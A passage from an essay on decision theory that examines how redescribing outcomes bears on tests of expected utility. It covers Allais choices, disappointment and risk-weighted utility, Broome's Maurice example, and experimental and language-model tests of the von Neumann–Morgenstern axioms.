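With separate draws, winning 500 usually means the other option would have paid nothing, so the agent has more to regret if it takes the 11% chance of 100. An analyst who records only probabilities would describe the last two rows identically and miss why the agent chose differently in them.

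An agent prone to disappointment compares what it got with what the same option might have paid. David Bell's criterion, in Baccelli and Mongin's simplified version, subtracts d(E − x) from the utility of winning x, where E is the option's expected winnings. The deduction increases with the shortfall E − x and is zero when x is at least E.

| | E | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
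| 100 for certain | 100 | u(100) | u(100) | u(100) |
| The three-way gamble | 139 | u(500) | u(0) − d(139) | u(100) − d(39) |
| 11% chance of 100 | 11 | u(100) | u(100) | u(0) − d(11) |
| 10% chance of 500 | 50 | u(500) | u(0) − d(50) | u(0) − d(50) |

Baccelli and Mongin again apply a worst-case rule, which chooses the option whose lowest entry is highest. The rule gives the first Allais choice but not the second, though they say it gives both. In the second problem, the lowest entries are u(0) − d(11) for the 11% chance of 100 and u(0) − d(50) for the chance of 500. A shortfall of 50 is more disappointing than one of 11, so the rule selects the chance of 100.

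Expected values do better. With utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1, and before any disappointment, the 500 side is ahead by 0.001 in both problems. The agent makes the Allais choices if disappointment reverses the first comparison but not the second:

0.89·d(39) + 0.01·d(139) > 0.001 > 0.90·d(50) − 0.89·d(11).

If d is 0.0002 times the square root of the shortfall, the left side is about 0.0011 and the right side about 0.0007, so both conditions hold. If disappointment is proportional to the shortfall, both hold only when the size of the disappointment falls within a range about 2.5% wide. If disappointment grows with the square of the shortfall, they can't both hold, whatever the utility of 100. So Bell's criterion can produce the Allais choices, but only for some disappointment functions.

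This agent violates the sure-thing principle if the outcomes are sums of money, but not if they also include the option's expected winnings. With expected winnings included, the two options in the first problem give "100 when expecting 100" and "100 when expecting 139" on balls 12 to 100. These are different outcomes, so the principle doesn't apply. The agent is maximising the expectation of one fixed utility function over the redescribed outcomes, and any agent that does so obeys the principle. Baccelli and Mongin are right that disappointment leads to violations when the outcomes are sums of money, but their dilemma doesn't apply to the redescribed outcomes.

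The usual complaint that the principle survives only because it never applies is correct for the Allais pair, but not for every pair of problems. Suppose one option pays 100 whichever of 100 balls is drawn, while the other pays 200 on balls 1 to 5, nothing on balls 6 to 10 and 100 on the rest. Both have expected winnings of 100. In a second problem, the shared part changes so that both options pay nothing on balls 11 to 55 and 200 on balls 56 to 100. The expected winnings are still 100, so the outcomes on the first ten balls are the same as before, even under the finer description. An agent that follows Bell's criterion must therefore rank the two options the same way in both problems. If it takes the certain 100 in the first problem but the other option in the second, disappointment of this kind doesn't explain its choices, although a dislike of refusing certain money might.

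Accounting for a single pair of choices is only weak evidence for any of these explanations. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, studied choices like Allais's and Kahneman and Tversky's over a wide range of values and found regularities that no prominent alternative to expected utility explains.

Mongin and Baccelli also argue from two-stage lotteries. Let l be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 500 and a 1/11 chance of nothing. In each Allais problem, the option that can pay 500 gives an 11% chance of playing l, and otherwise pays 100 in the first problem and nothing in the second. Once the agent is playing l, they say, losing is disappointing because the agent missed out on 500, which is true in both problems, and what it might have won at the first stage no longer matters. So there is no reason to describe the losing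 outcome as "0 with disappointment" in one problem and plain 0 in the other, unless the agent treats a two-stage lottery differently from the equivalent one-stage lottery, which vNM theory doesn't allow.

This objection is good if the bad 0 is bad because of a feeling that arises at the end. It is weaker if the agent cares about having refused a certain 100, because that remains true however many stages follow. But such an agent will behave oddly. Suppose it takes the 10% chance of 500 in the second problem and reaches l, and the experimenter then offers a certain 100 instead. If the agent refuses and loses, it will now get the bad 0, so l has an expected utility of about 0.891 and the agent accepts the 100. An observer who sees only money will say that the agent has abandoned its plan and ended up with the 11% chance of 100 that it turned down. Under the finer description it hasn't reversed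 any preference, but it would have paid a little to prevent the offer.

### Buchak's dilemma

Lara Buchak, a philosopher, thinks it can be rational to make the Allais choices and that redescribing the outcomes is the wrong way to defend them. In her theory, an agent has an attitude to risk as well as utilities and probabilities. Put an option's outcomes in order from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ, and let Pₖ be the probability of getting the kth outcome or a better one. The option's risk-weighted expected utility is

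u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Risk-weighted expected utility values a gamble at its worst utility plus each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that improvement. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* discusses an agent, Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². She values a fair coin toss between utilities of 100 and 0 at 25. If the outcomes 0, 100 and 500 have utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1 for her, she makes the usual Allais choices. She prefers 100 for certain (0.8) to an 89% chance of 100, a 10% chance of 500 and a 1% chance of 0 (0.786), but prefers a 10% chance of 500 (0.01) to an 11% chance of 100 (0.0097).

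Buchak poses a dilemma for an analyst who tries to represent Rhoda as an expected-utility maximiser by describing the outcomes more finely. If he doesn't restrict the utilities of the finer outcomes, he can attribute almost any utilities, and any probabilities at all, to her. If he restricts the utilities enough to avoid this, no consistent assignment of them will fit her preferences.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew looks for a way between the two. In *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, he treats an outcome together with the option that produced it as a single, finer outcome. This alone would leave the utilities nearly free, since no finer outcome could arise from more than one option. So he calculates each one from the utility of getting the same thing for certain, multiplied by

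[r(Pₖ) − r(Pₖ₊₁)] / (the probability of the kth outcome),

where r(Pₖ₊₁) is zero for the best outcome. The multipliers are chosen so that the ordinary expected utility of the finer outcomes equals the risk-weighted expected utility of the original ones.

Buchak had considered a similar method and found that it gave contradictory answers when two outcomes had the same utility. For example, suppose one outcome has a probability of 20%, another has 10%, and both have a utility of 5. Their multipliers could be 1.2 and 0.9, or 1 and 1.3, depending on which came first in the list. Pettigrew avoids this by combining outcomes with equal utility before he calculates anything. Buchak accepts that this makes the assignment consistent, but she has a new objection:

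| Rhoda's outcomes | Worst (30%) | Middle (30%) | Best (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for certain | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Multiplier | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Utility of the finer outcome | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| The same, after taking 3 from the first row | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| The same, after taking 5 from the first row | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The finer utilities in the third row average 4.14, which is the option's risk-weighted expected utility, but the best outcome now has the lowest utility. Subtracting the same number from every utility in the first row doesn't change any of Rhoda's preferences between options, yet it changes the order of the finer outcomes. If there is a fact about which of these outcomes she prefers, the new utilities can't represent it.

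Buchak had also objected that decision theory is about choosing means to ends, so utilities should belong to the ends alone. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* replies that people reasonably care about how an outcome comes about, as when someone thinks it worse to kill a prisoner than to let a firing squad do it. On this view, the utility of getting something for certain is a baseline that the option's riskiness raises or lowers, much as the agent's own part in a death changes how bad it is.

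For an analyst who sees only choices, Pettigrew's description has an advantage over unrestricted redescription. Rhoda's choices could refute it, because r and the utilities for certain outcomes limit which further choices are consistent with it. But her choices can't favour it over Buchak's theory, since the two theories rank the options the same way. Rhoda violates the vNM axioms over the original outcomes and maximises expected utility over Pettigrew's finer ones, and no choice between these options could show which set of outcomes her preferences are about.

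*Why you must maximize expected utility* answers the worry about emptiness by saying that an agent may care about anything, but there are many things it doesn't care about, and decision theory constrains its choices with respect to those. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that we often have good evidence about what people care about. We can safely assume that players in the world chess championship want to win and know where the pieces are, so we can use expected utility theory to learn something about their moves. Rhoda's choices over lotteries don't give the analyst this kind of evidence.

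### Odds the agent doesn't believe

An agent can also appear to violate independence when the analyst describes the outcomes correctly but misjudges the probabilities the agent assigns to them. *Rabin's Paradox*, a LessWrong discussion of why people refuse small favourable bets, includes the suggestion that people allow for the chance of being cheated even when they are told there is no trick.

Suppose an agent cares only about money, with utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 for winning nothing, 100 and 500. It trusts the experimenter to hand over a certain 100, but thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that he will rig any draw so that it wins nothing. The first gamble then has an expected utility of 0.998 × 0.901, or about 0.8992, which is less than 0.9, so the agent takes the certain 100. In the second problem both options depend on a draw, so the agent distrusts them equally. It takes the 10% chance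 of 500, which has an expected utility of 0.0998, compared with 0.0988 for the alternative. The agent therefore makes the usual Allais choices while having a single utility function over money.

Offering the 99% chance of 100 won't distinguish this agent from the one that dislikes refusing certain money, since both will take the option with a chance of 500. Letting the agent check the balls and draw one itself would help more. If it then takes the gamble in the first problem, distrust was probably the reason for its earlier choice. If it still takes the certain 100, it may dislike refusing certain money, or it may now suspect that the experimenter won't pay.

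Disbelief can also hide a violation. An agent that values certainty over and above money may doubt that the "certain" 100 is certain, choose the option with a chance of 500 in both problems, and so pass the test.

If the analyst can attribute different beliefs to the agent on each occasion, any record of choices will count as consistent with the axioms. He can always say that the agent expected the chosen lottery to pay 500 and the rejected one to pay nothing. He therefore needs an independent reason to attribute these beliefs to the agent, just as he does for outcomes.

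### Refusing every risk of death

No finite choice record can refute continuity on its own. Suppose an agent prefers $10 to getting nothing, prefers getting nothing to death, and won't accept any chance of death for $10, however small. Continuity requires some gamble between $10 and death to be exactly as good as getting nothing. No such gamble exists for this agent, because a certain $10 is better than getting nothing and any gamble with a chance of death is worse.

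The analyst offers gambles with smaller and smaller chances of death, and the agent refuses them all. Let ε be the smallest chance he has tried. Give $10 a utility of 1, nothing a utility of 0 and death a utility of −1/ε. A gamble with a chance δ of death then has an expected utility of

(1 − δ) − δ/ε.

Since δ is at least ε, this is at most −δ, so an expected-utility maximiser would also refuse every gamble. If the smallest chance of death was one in a million, a utility of minus a million for death explains all the refusals. If the agent then refuses a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance, the analyst can lower the utility to minus a billion. No single utility would explain refusals at every possible chance of death, but the analyst will never observe them all.

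This is true of any record from an agent that obeys the other three axioms. If its strict choices failed Fishburn's condition, some mixture of the chosen lotteries would be the same lottery as the matching mixture of the rejected ones. But independence, applied to one choice at a time, and then transitivity imply that the agent strictly prefers the first mixture to the second. It can't strictly prefer a lottery to itself, so its choices must satisfy the condition.

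The analyst might assume that death is at most a million times as bad as $10 is good. If the agent even once refuses $10 that comes with a one-in-a-billion chance of death, his choice is inconsistent with that limit. But this only shows that the agent cares more about avoiding death than the analyst had assumed.

An apparent failure of continuity can also come from how the outcomes are described. The person who crosses a street to pick up a $10 bill might refuse $10 from a stranger to play a game with the same tiny chance of death. If the outcomes are described only as money and death, he has accepted a lottery once and refused the same lottery once. A very low utility for death would explain the refusal but not the crossing, and no utility function explains both. The conflict disappears if he thinks dying in a stranger's game is worse than dying in a traffic accident.

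## Rules for when two outcomes count as different

An analyst who splits an outcome whenever a record of choices seems to violate the axioms, as with the two ways of dying, will never find a violation. But refusing to split any outcome would lead the analyst to misjudge people like Beatriz. Philosophers have therefore looked for a rule for which distinctions to allow. Much of their discussion concerns Maurice, a character in John Broome's 1991 book *Weighing Goods*.

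### Maurice's holidays

Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains. Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't bother him, because it seems cultured to him.

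If the outcomes are just home, Rome and the mountains, his preferences form a cycle and no utility function fits them. Broome considers splitting "home" into staying at home when this is cowardly and staying at home when it isn't. Maurice's preferences then require

u(home, not cowardly) > u(Rome) > u(mountains) > u(home, cowardly),

and utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 will do. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out that such cases are easy to make up. The agent only has to care about two or more features of the options, at least one of which matters in some comparisons and not in others.

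Maurice could still contradict himself with these four outcomes if he had to choose among all three holidays. Staying at home would then be cowardly, so he should go to Rome. Going mountaineering would reverse his preference for Rome over the mountains, and staying at home would reverse his preference for the mountains over a cowardly stay at home.

### The emptiness objection

Broome saw that anyone can use the same method to excuse any cycle, whether or not the agent has a sensible reason for it. Filipović's example is Herb, who can buy shares in Fiat, Renault or Volkswagen and only wants a high return. He likes the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Renault, hates Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, and hates Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, so he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is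 Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", the cycle disappears, as Maurice's did. Because we can do this for every cycle, transitivity no longer excludes any set of pairwise preferences.

Broome directed this objection at a view he names after David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he describes a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean, unlike an extreme one, adds that a person can't rationally hold certain preferences together, such as those that violate transitivity. The von Neumann–Morgenstern standard is moderate in this sense.

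Transitivity excludes nothing unless the moderate Humean stops Herb from treating Fiat as a different outcome when the alternative changes. She can either count Fiat as one outcome whatever the alternative, or count it as two and require Herb to be indifferent between them. Both rules give an analyst the same test result, because a utility function that assigns two outcomes the same number in effect treats them as one. But both also imply that Herb can't rationally prefer one version of Fiat to the other, which is a ban on an individual preference. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean must either give up Humeanism or let people choose in any pattern they like.

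### Three rules

Broome gives up Humeanism. He counts two outcomes as different exactly when they differ in a way that would make it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier and ties it to goodness, so a fact can be a justifier if it makes the outcome better or worse.

Lara Buchak compared this rule with two others in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, and Baccelli and Mongin discuss all three. One, which she drew from James Dreier (*Rational preference*, 1996), says that two outcomes are different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. The other comes from Philip Pettit, who thinks that properties motivate us. Under his rule, outcomes are different if and only if they differ in properties that the agent wants or shuns. For example, if John wants to go to the cinema but his mother wants him to spend the evening with her, the outing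 has one property he wants and another he would like to avoid.

| Rule | Maurice's two ways of staying at home | Beatriz's fresh and overripe oranges | What choices alone can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational preference (Broome) | Different if avoiding cowardice is a good reason | Different, since it is reasonable to want fruit that keeps | Nothing about which differences are justifiers |
| Actual preference (Dreier) | Different if he prefers one to the other | Different if she prefers one to the other | Beatriz's preference, but not Maurice's |
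| Wanted or shunned properties (Pettit) | Different if he minds being a coward | Different if she minds fruit spoiling | Whether a guess about properties predicts new choices |

An analyst who uses Broome's rule needs a theory of good reasons, and he can't get one by watching people choose. Readers of Broome disagree about how to apply the rule to Maurice. Filipović takes him to mean that Maurice has a justifier if staying at home really would be cowardly. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes the rule to imply that the two ways of staying at home are the same outcome. But an advantage of the rule is that the analyst can list the outcomes before he sees any choices. If he decides that nobody has a good reason to care which shares he offers alongside Fiat, Herb's choices will fail the test.

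The rule of actual preference works well for Beatriz. Alphonso can offer to charge her a penny to swap an overripe orange for a fresh one. If she pays, he has good evidence that she distinguishes them, provided he can assume that an orange offered in this swap is the same outcome as an orange in her other trades. He can't use this test on Maurice, for reasons explained below.

With Pettit's rule, Alphonso can guess that Beatriz cares about how long fruit will keep, and then see whether she pays more for fresher apples. He can guess that Maurice hates being a coward, and then see whether Maurice also chooses a parachute jump over staying home. Unlike predictions about outcomes tagged with their occasion, these could fail. But an analyst who may suppose any property could say that Herb avoids the property of being Fiat shares bought when Volkswagen was available. Banning properties that mention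 the alternatives wouldn't help much. In Filipović's example, Herb expects Italian shares to do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War, but he thinks of this only when he compares Fiat with Volkswagen.

Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Pettit's rule is separate from Dreier's, since the properties an agent wants are her reasons for preferring one outcome to another. The rules can differ when a wanted property exactly offsets an unwanted one. Pettit's rule then distinguishes two outcomes that Dreier's treats as one, but the agent assigns both the same utility, so the test gives the same result under either rule.

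### Reasons the agent doesn't have, and reasons it shouldn't have

Suppose another man makes the same choices as Maurice, but it has never occurred to him that staying at home could be cowardly, and he hasn't noticed that his preferences are cyclic. If cowardice is a justifier, Broome's rule gives the analyst four outcomes, and the choices show no cycle. Dreier objects that a person may not have the unusual preference that would make his choices rational, in which case "it might be a real violation". The second man doesn't distinguish between the two ways of staying at home, so he has only three outcomes, and the analyst's finer list hides a genuine cycle.

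Baccelli and Mongin accept this objection, but they think Broome's rule can still help when evidence about the agent is hard to collect. The analyst can charitably assume that the agent has whatever reason would make sense of her choices. They find this assumption convincing in the case of the woman whose host offers her cocaine, and it is probably the best guess about her. But an analyst who wants to verify that an agent is consistent can't use the assumption as evidence, because he would be assuming the consistency he set out to check.

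In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Schwarz worries about the opposite mistake. Suppose an agent pays a penny to exchange a $10 bill for one whose serial number ends in 7, even though rationality requires indifference between the two. If Broome's rule makes the two bills the same outcome, she has given away a penny for nothing, and her choices fail the test as long as we assume that she prefers more money to less. Schwarz thinks this misdescribes her, because she is doing exactly what she should given what she wants, and any fault is in the desire itself. The same objection applies to *Money-Pump Arguments*, which treats outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain.

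So a list of justifiers can be too fine for one agent, like the second man, and too coarse for another, like the woman with the bills.

Schwarz wants no substantial limits on how we describe outcomes. Any behaviour then fits expected utility theory, which he thinks is right, because we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. He considers the dispute largely verbal. Economists who want to predict what people will buy use "utility" for a function of material goods, while philosophers usually mean a function of everything the agent ultimately cares about. He denies that this makes redescription unsystematic, because a philosopher can decide once and for all that an outcome is a complete possible world, containing everything that would be true if the agent took the option. This is a good answer to what utility is, but it doesn't help an analyst who can observe only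 choices, because no complete world occurs twice.

It is also unclear what Broome means by "rational". Baccelli and Mongin distinguish a thin sense, in which a preference is rational if it fits with the agent's other preferences, from a thick sense, in which there must also be good reasons for it. They think decision theory mostly needs the thin sense. We can then ask whether the polite guest chose consistently without asking whether politeness is worth caring about. But in the thin sense, it isn't clear what would stop Herb from splitting Fiat.

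The thick sense would stop Herb, but Filipović argues that it gives no clear answer in slightly different cases. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but knows that he would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly if he had just refused to go and see some. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a worse outcome, we seem to need to know already whether Maurice can rationally treat the two cases differently. If silliness counts, we also need some reason why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat doesn't. Filipović suspects that Broome would say silliness doesn't count, but isn't sure.

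### Finding out what the agent prefers

If they had to pick one of the three rules, Baccelli and Mongin would choose the rule of actual preference. They object that the evidence it requires is hard to get, partly because the analyst has to establish both that the agent can distinguish the outcomes as he does and that she ranks them as he supposes. The first doesn't guarantee the second, since a guest might understand that taking the largest slice is rude and take it anyway.

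Dreier suggests asking the agent whether she considers two outcomes different. This could work with Maurice or the polite guest, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it would work with someone who makes the usual Allais choices. If we ask her whether winning nothing on ball 11 is a different outcome in the two problems, she may not understand the question, because a theorist invented the distinction. She might tell us that she would have regretted taking the gamble. But regret could affect her preferences in several ways, and some of them don't involve treating winning nothing as two different outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin don't expect experiments to do better than questions here.

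The rule also fails if the agent has preferential gaps. A woman might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album, and still have none if choosing the egg means losing a dollar. The rule then counts the album as the same outcome as both the egg and the egg minus a dollar. But she prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, so those are different outcomes and the album can't be the same as both. To avoid this contradiction, the analyst has to assume that a lack of preference always means indifference and that indifference is transitive. Both assumptions follow from the vNM axioms, so he would be assuming part of what he wanted to test.

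### Comparisons that nobody can offer

Suppose the analyst wants to find out whether Maurice would rather go mountaineering or stay at home without being a coward. The analyst can't offer him this choice, because staying at home becomes cowardly once mountaineering is on offer. Nor can the analyst offer him a choice between staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one, because mountaineering is available in the first case and not in the second. Broome calls preferences practical if they concern options that an agent could really choose between, so Maurice's preferences in both comparisons are impractical.

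The problem grows quickly when every outcome includes the option the agent turned down. If Maurice chooses between two of three holidays at a time, each holiday comes in two versions, which makes six outcomes and 15 pairs. Completeness requires him to compare the outcomes in all 15 pairs, but only three pairs can be real choices. Ten holidays would make 90 outcomes and 4,005 pairs, of which only 45 could be real choices.

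Transitivity still has consequences, but no observer can test them. Maurice prefers a non-cowardly stay at home to Rome, and Rome to the mountains, so he must prefer a non-cowardly stay at home to the mountains. He must also prefer it to a cowardly one. If he didn't, he would violate transitivity, but no choice he could make would show it. Continuity also requires him to be indifferent between mountaineering and some gamble over the two ways of staying at home, which his choices couldn't show either.

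This generalizes the problem with the mother's coin, where describing the outcomes more finely produced lotteries that couldn't exist. Decision theorists have long tolerated a similar problem. Filipović notes that Savage's theory uses constant acts, which give the same outcome whatever happens, and that hardly any of these could be real options.

Dreier thinks an agent can discover such preferences by imagination. Maurice can ask himself whether he would prefer staying at home to going mountaineering if staying at home weren't cowardly. If he would, Dreier considers his preferences transitive, and if not, Dreier considers him irrational. The axioms then constrain practical and impractical preferences together, so transitivity isn't empty.

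Mamou replies with two more travellers who make the same choices as Maurice between pairs of holidays. Mauricette loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home. She likes Rome even more, but an old rivalry between Italy and her own country makes her homesick there if she could have stayed at home. She doesn't prefer any kind of stay at home to skiing, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, although her preferences seem just as reasonable. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that when Rome is on offer, she enjoys the relief of avoiding homesickness so much that she would rather stay at home than go skiing. She passes Maurice's test, but her homesickness in Rome is what makes sense of her cycle.

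Dreier could answer that Mauricette should consider two versions of Rome instead of two versions of home. Mamou allows for a reply of this kind, but thinks that checking every comparison that might depend on the alternatives is too much to ask of an agent. The analyst also has to know which outcome the traveller splits before he knows what to ask her to imagine.

He can make some progress with choices by offering all three holidays together. If each traveller's reasons carry over to the longer menu, they will choose differently:

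| Traveller | What depends on the menu | Choice from all three |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice | Home is cowardly if the mountains are on offer | Rome |
| Mauricette | Rome makes her homesick if home is on offer | Mountains |
| Alanis | As for Mauricette, and home is a relief if Rome is on offer | Home |

An analyst who already suspects cowardice can therefore test that explanation against Maurice's answer. If he waits for the answer before choosing an explanation, he can find one for whichever holiday Maurice picks, and someone who chooses at random will look as reasonable as Maurice.

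Filipović raises a different objection, that Herb can pass Dreier's test. Herb likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault, so he may well say that he prefers Fiat in that case to Volkswagen, and to Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. An agent with circular choices can have whatever impractical preferences transitivity requires. We would then call Herb consistent even though his choices were still circular.

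### A separate theory of descriptions

Mamou also defends moderate Humeanism directly against Broome. He argues that whenever we apply decision theory to a problem, we assume that our description of the problem includes everything the agent cares about. Savage made this a condition of his theory, writing that a description of the world "must leave no relevant aspect undescribed". If we describe a bet on the colour of a ball only in terms of money, we assume that the agent takes no pleasure in the colour.

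On this view, Maurice can't claim that the lists of three and four outcomes are both complete. He is irrational if the list of three contains everything he cares about, but not if he needs the list of four. We can't use decision theory to determine which list is right. Mamou wants us to settle that with a separate theory of representation before applying decision theory. A moderate Humean can then accept limits on how we describe a problem, because her view only concerns preferences once we have described the problem. Broome assumed in his argument that she had to reject such limits.

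Mamou keeps the two theories apart because otherwise we couldn't tell a bad description from bad reasoning. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the options were 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die, most preferred to take the chance. The usual verdict is that these preferences are inconsistent. Mamou points out that this verdict assumes people care only about the numbers of deaths and survivors, so that saving 200 of the 600 and letting 400 die are the same outcome to them.

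Jeffrey's theory of preferences between propositions doesn't remove the need for a separate theory of when outcomes differ, even though it gives a proposition the same value however we divide it into more specific ones. Suppose Maurice thinks there is an even chance that staying at home would be cowardly. With the utilities above, "Maurice stays at home" has a value of 1.5, the average of 3 and 0. This puts it between Rome at 2 and the mountains at 1, so he has a transitive ranking of all three. But he learns from each actual offer whether staying at home would be cowardly, so his choices still form a cycle. Mamou concludes that Jeffrey's theory doesn't settle whether Maurice should have evaluated staying at home in general or the particular kind he faced.

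Mamou admits that someone could still argue against Humeanism at the earlier stage, when we decide how to describe the problem. Filipović makes that argument. If the description has to include whatever matters to the agent, Herb's must include the alternatives to Fiat, which matter a great deal to him, and his preferences become transitive. In effect, Herb's interests count twice, once when he ranks the outcomes and once when we decide what the outcomes are. We could exclude some of the differences he cares about, but then we would need a theory of which preferences people ought to have, and rationality would require more than consistency.

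Even if Mamou has successfully defended moderate Humeanism, the defence doesn't help an analyst watching Maurice, because Mamou's division of labour requires someone else to have already supplied the correct list of outcomes.

### Outcomes that can appear on any menu

Filipović would rather give up the finer descriptions. He proposes identifying outcomes with things the agent could choose, exchange and end up with, regardless of the alternatives. Stolen money and money received as a gift can still be different outcomes, because either could appear on any menu. Beatriz's fresh and overripe oranges also remain different. But staying at home is the same outcome whatever Maurice turns down, so his preferences violate transitivity.

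Filipović argues that finer descriptions don't protect anyone from a money pump. Suppose Maurice is about to go mountaineering, which he values at 1. He pays a trader a small fee to go to Rome instead, which he values at 2, and then another to stay at home, which he values at 3. The trader then offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, because he would be refusing the mountains, and he values that at 0. So he pays a third fee to go mountaineering and is back where he started. Each time he paid for something he preferred, and his preferences over the four outcomes were transitive throughout.

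Broome answers that this is unfair to Maurice, because the trader's last offer changed what he already had, which is like stealing someone's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader knew nothing that Maurice didn't, and that money-pump arguments are supposed to show that consistent agents are protected from exactly this sort of trader. Maurice could protect himself by planning ahead. If he expects the trader to offer the mountains again, he should keep the trip to Rome, which he would also choose if offered all three holidays at once.

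Filipović thinks transitivity is required in some settings but not in others, and that someone with Maurice's preferences could sensibly take the first acceptable holiday that comes along, so he doesn't conclude that Maurice is irrational. An analyst can at least offer an agent any two outcomes of this kind and see which it takes. The analyst can show that Maurice's choices between pairs of holidays violate the axioms, but only on a list of outcomes that leaves out something Maurice cares about.

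## What tests on people and language models assume about outcomes

An experimenter must choose a list of outcomes before asking any questions. When people choose between gambles, the outcomes are usually sums of money, and the experimenter assumes that $10 is the same outcome in every gamble that can pay it.

### Gambles for money

The choices13k dataset can't expose violations of expected utility without a further assumption about utility, because its prizes came from a continuous range. Assuming that utility rises with money gives the test some power. The table shows how many people Lim and Strzalecki found to fail each version, out of those whose questions could have exposed a failure.

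| Requirement on utility | Questions answered the same way all five times | Each person's more frequent answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |
| Rises with money | 92 of 1,024 (9%) | 414 of 2,035 (20%) |
| Rises with money, but no faster at higher sums | 616 of 2,008 (31%) | 1,791 of 4,335 (41%) |

The test in the second row assumes that everyone wants more money. The third also assumes that no one likes risk, so some of the 616 may like risk and still choose consistently.

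The zeros in the first row also depend on how the analyst treats repeated questions. The dataset has 4,741 people who answered at least two different questions, but only 2,183 of them answered at least two questions the same way all five times. The other 2,558 must each have switched at least once between the same two lotteries. If a prize is the same outcome each time and every answer shows a strict preference, more than half of the 4,741 violated expected utility. There are good reasons to leave out the switches, since people may be indifferent or make mistakes, but doing so reduces the share of people counted as violating expected utility from over half to none.

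### Dividing a budget

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, gave each subject 50 budgets to divide among three securities, whose prices changed from one budget to the next. One of three equally likely states would occur, and each security paid one token in a different state.

To measure inconsistency, they used an index that Sydney Afriat proposed in 1973, the critical cost-efficiency index. It is the largest fraction to which the analyst can shrink every budget without leaving any contradiction between the choices. Varian's shopper, who twice spent 5 on one basket when she could have had the other for 4, scores 0.8. Someone whose choices never conflict scores 1. Dembo and colleagues calculated three scores for each subject, one for each of three standards:

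| Standard | Share scoring exactly 1 | Share scoring above 0.95 | What utility may depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some increasing utility function fits | 16.1% | 63.1% | The whole portfolio, including which state pays what |
| It also respects stochastic dominance | 0% | 28.0% | Only the chances of getting each number of tokens |
| It also has the expected-utility form | 0% | 16.1% | The average utility of the tokens |

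Suppose the first security costs twice as much as the second, and a subject buys 20 units of the first and 10 of the second. She could have spent less by buying 10 of the first and 20 of the second, with the same chances of winning the same numbers of tokens. If she cares only about tokens, she has made a mistake. But if she enjoys winning in the first state more than in the second, tokens in the two states are different outcomes and her choice makes sense. Only the first standard allows for this. The share of subjects scoring above 0.95 falls by more than half between the first standard and the second, so the test results depend heavily on assuming that the states are interchangeable.

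Dembo and colleagues conclude that independence is not the main problem for expected utility. For 85.1% of subjects, the second score was further below 1 than the third was below the second. When they recalculated the scores on 1,000 random halves of each subject's choices, the difference was statistically significant for 84.5%. This finding challenges the many theories that explain the Allais choices by weakening only independence.

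Redescribing the outcomes wouldn't easily explain the choices of the 83.9% of subjects who fail even the first standard. That standard lets utility depend on the portfolio in any way, as long as more tokens are better. It therefore already allows for a subject's disappointment at winning less than her portfolio might have paid. To make the contradictory choices consistent, the analyst would have to include something outside the portfolio, such as the budget the subject was choosing from or the occasion. Theories with cyclic preferences don't explain these choices either, because every subject who failed the first standard had at least one pair of choices that directly contradicted each other, and those theories only permit longer cycles.

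GPT-3.5, an early language model, scored higher than people on the same index. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave it four kinds of budget to divide and found average scores above 0.997, though each budget covered only two goods.

### Testing the axioms on language models

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote a separate test for each of the four vNM axioms:

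- Completeness: they asked each question twice with the options in opposite orders, for example $100 today or $105 tomorrow. The model passed if it chose the same option both times.
- Transitivity: they offered three options in pairs and looked for cycles. One set consisted of telling a lie that saves someone's life, telling the truth and so causing the death, and staying silent with the same result.
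- Continuity: they offered $20 for certain or a gamble on $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. The model passed if it switched between the two options only once.
- Independence: they checked whether mixing both options with the same third lottery reversed the choice. A model that takes $30 over $20 should also take a 67% chance of $30 over a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases.

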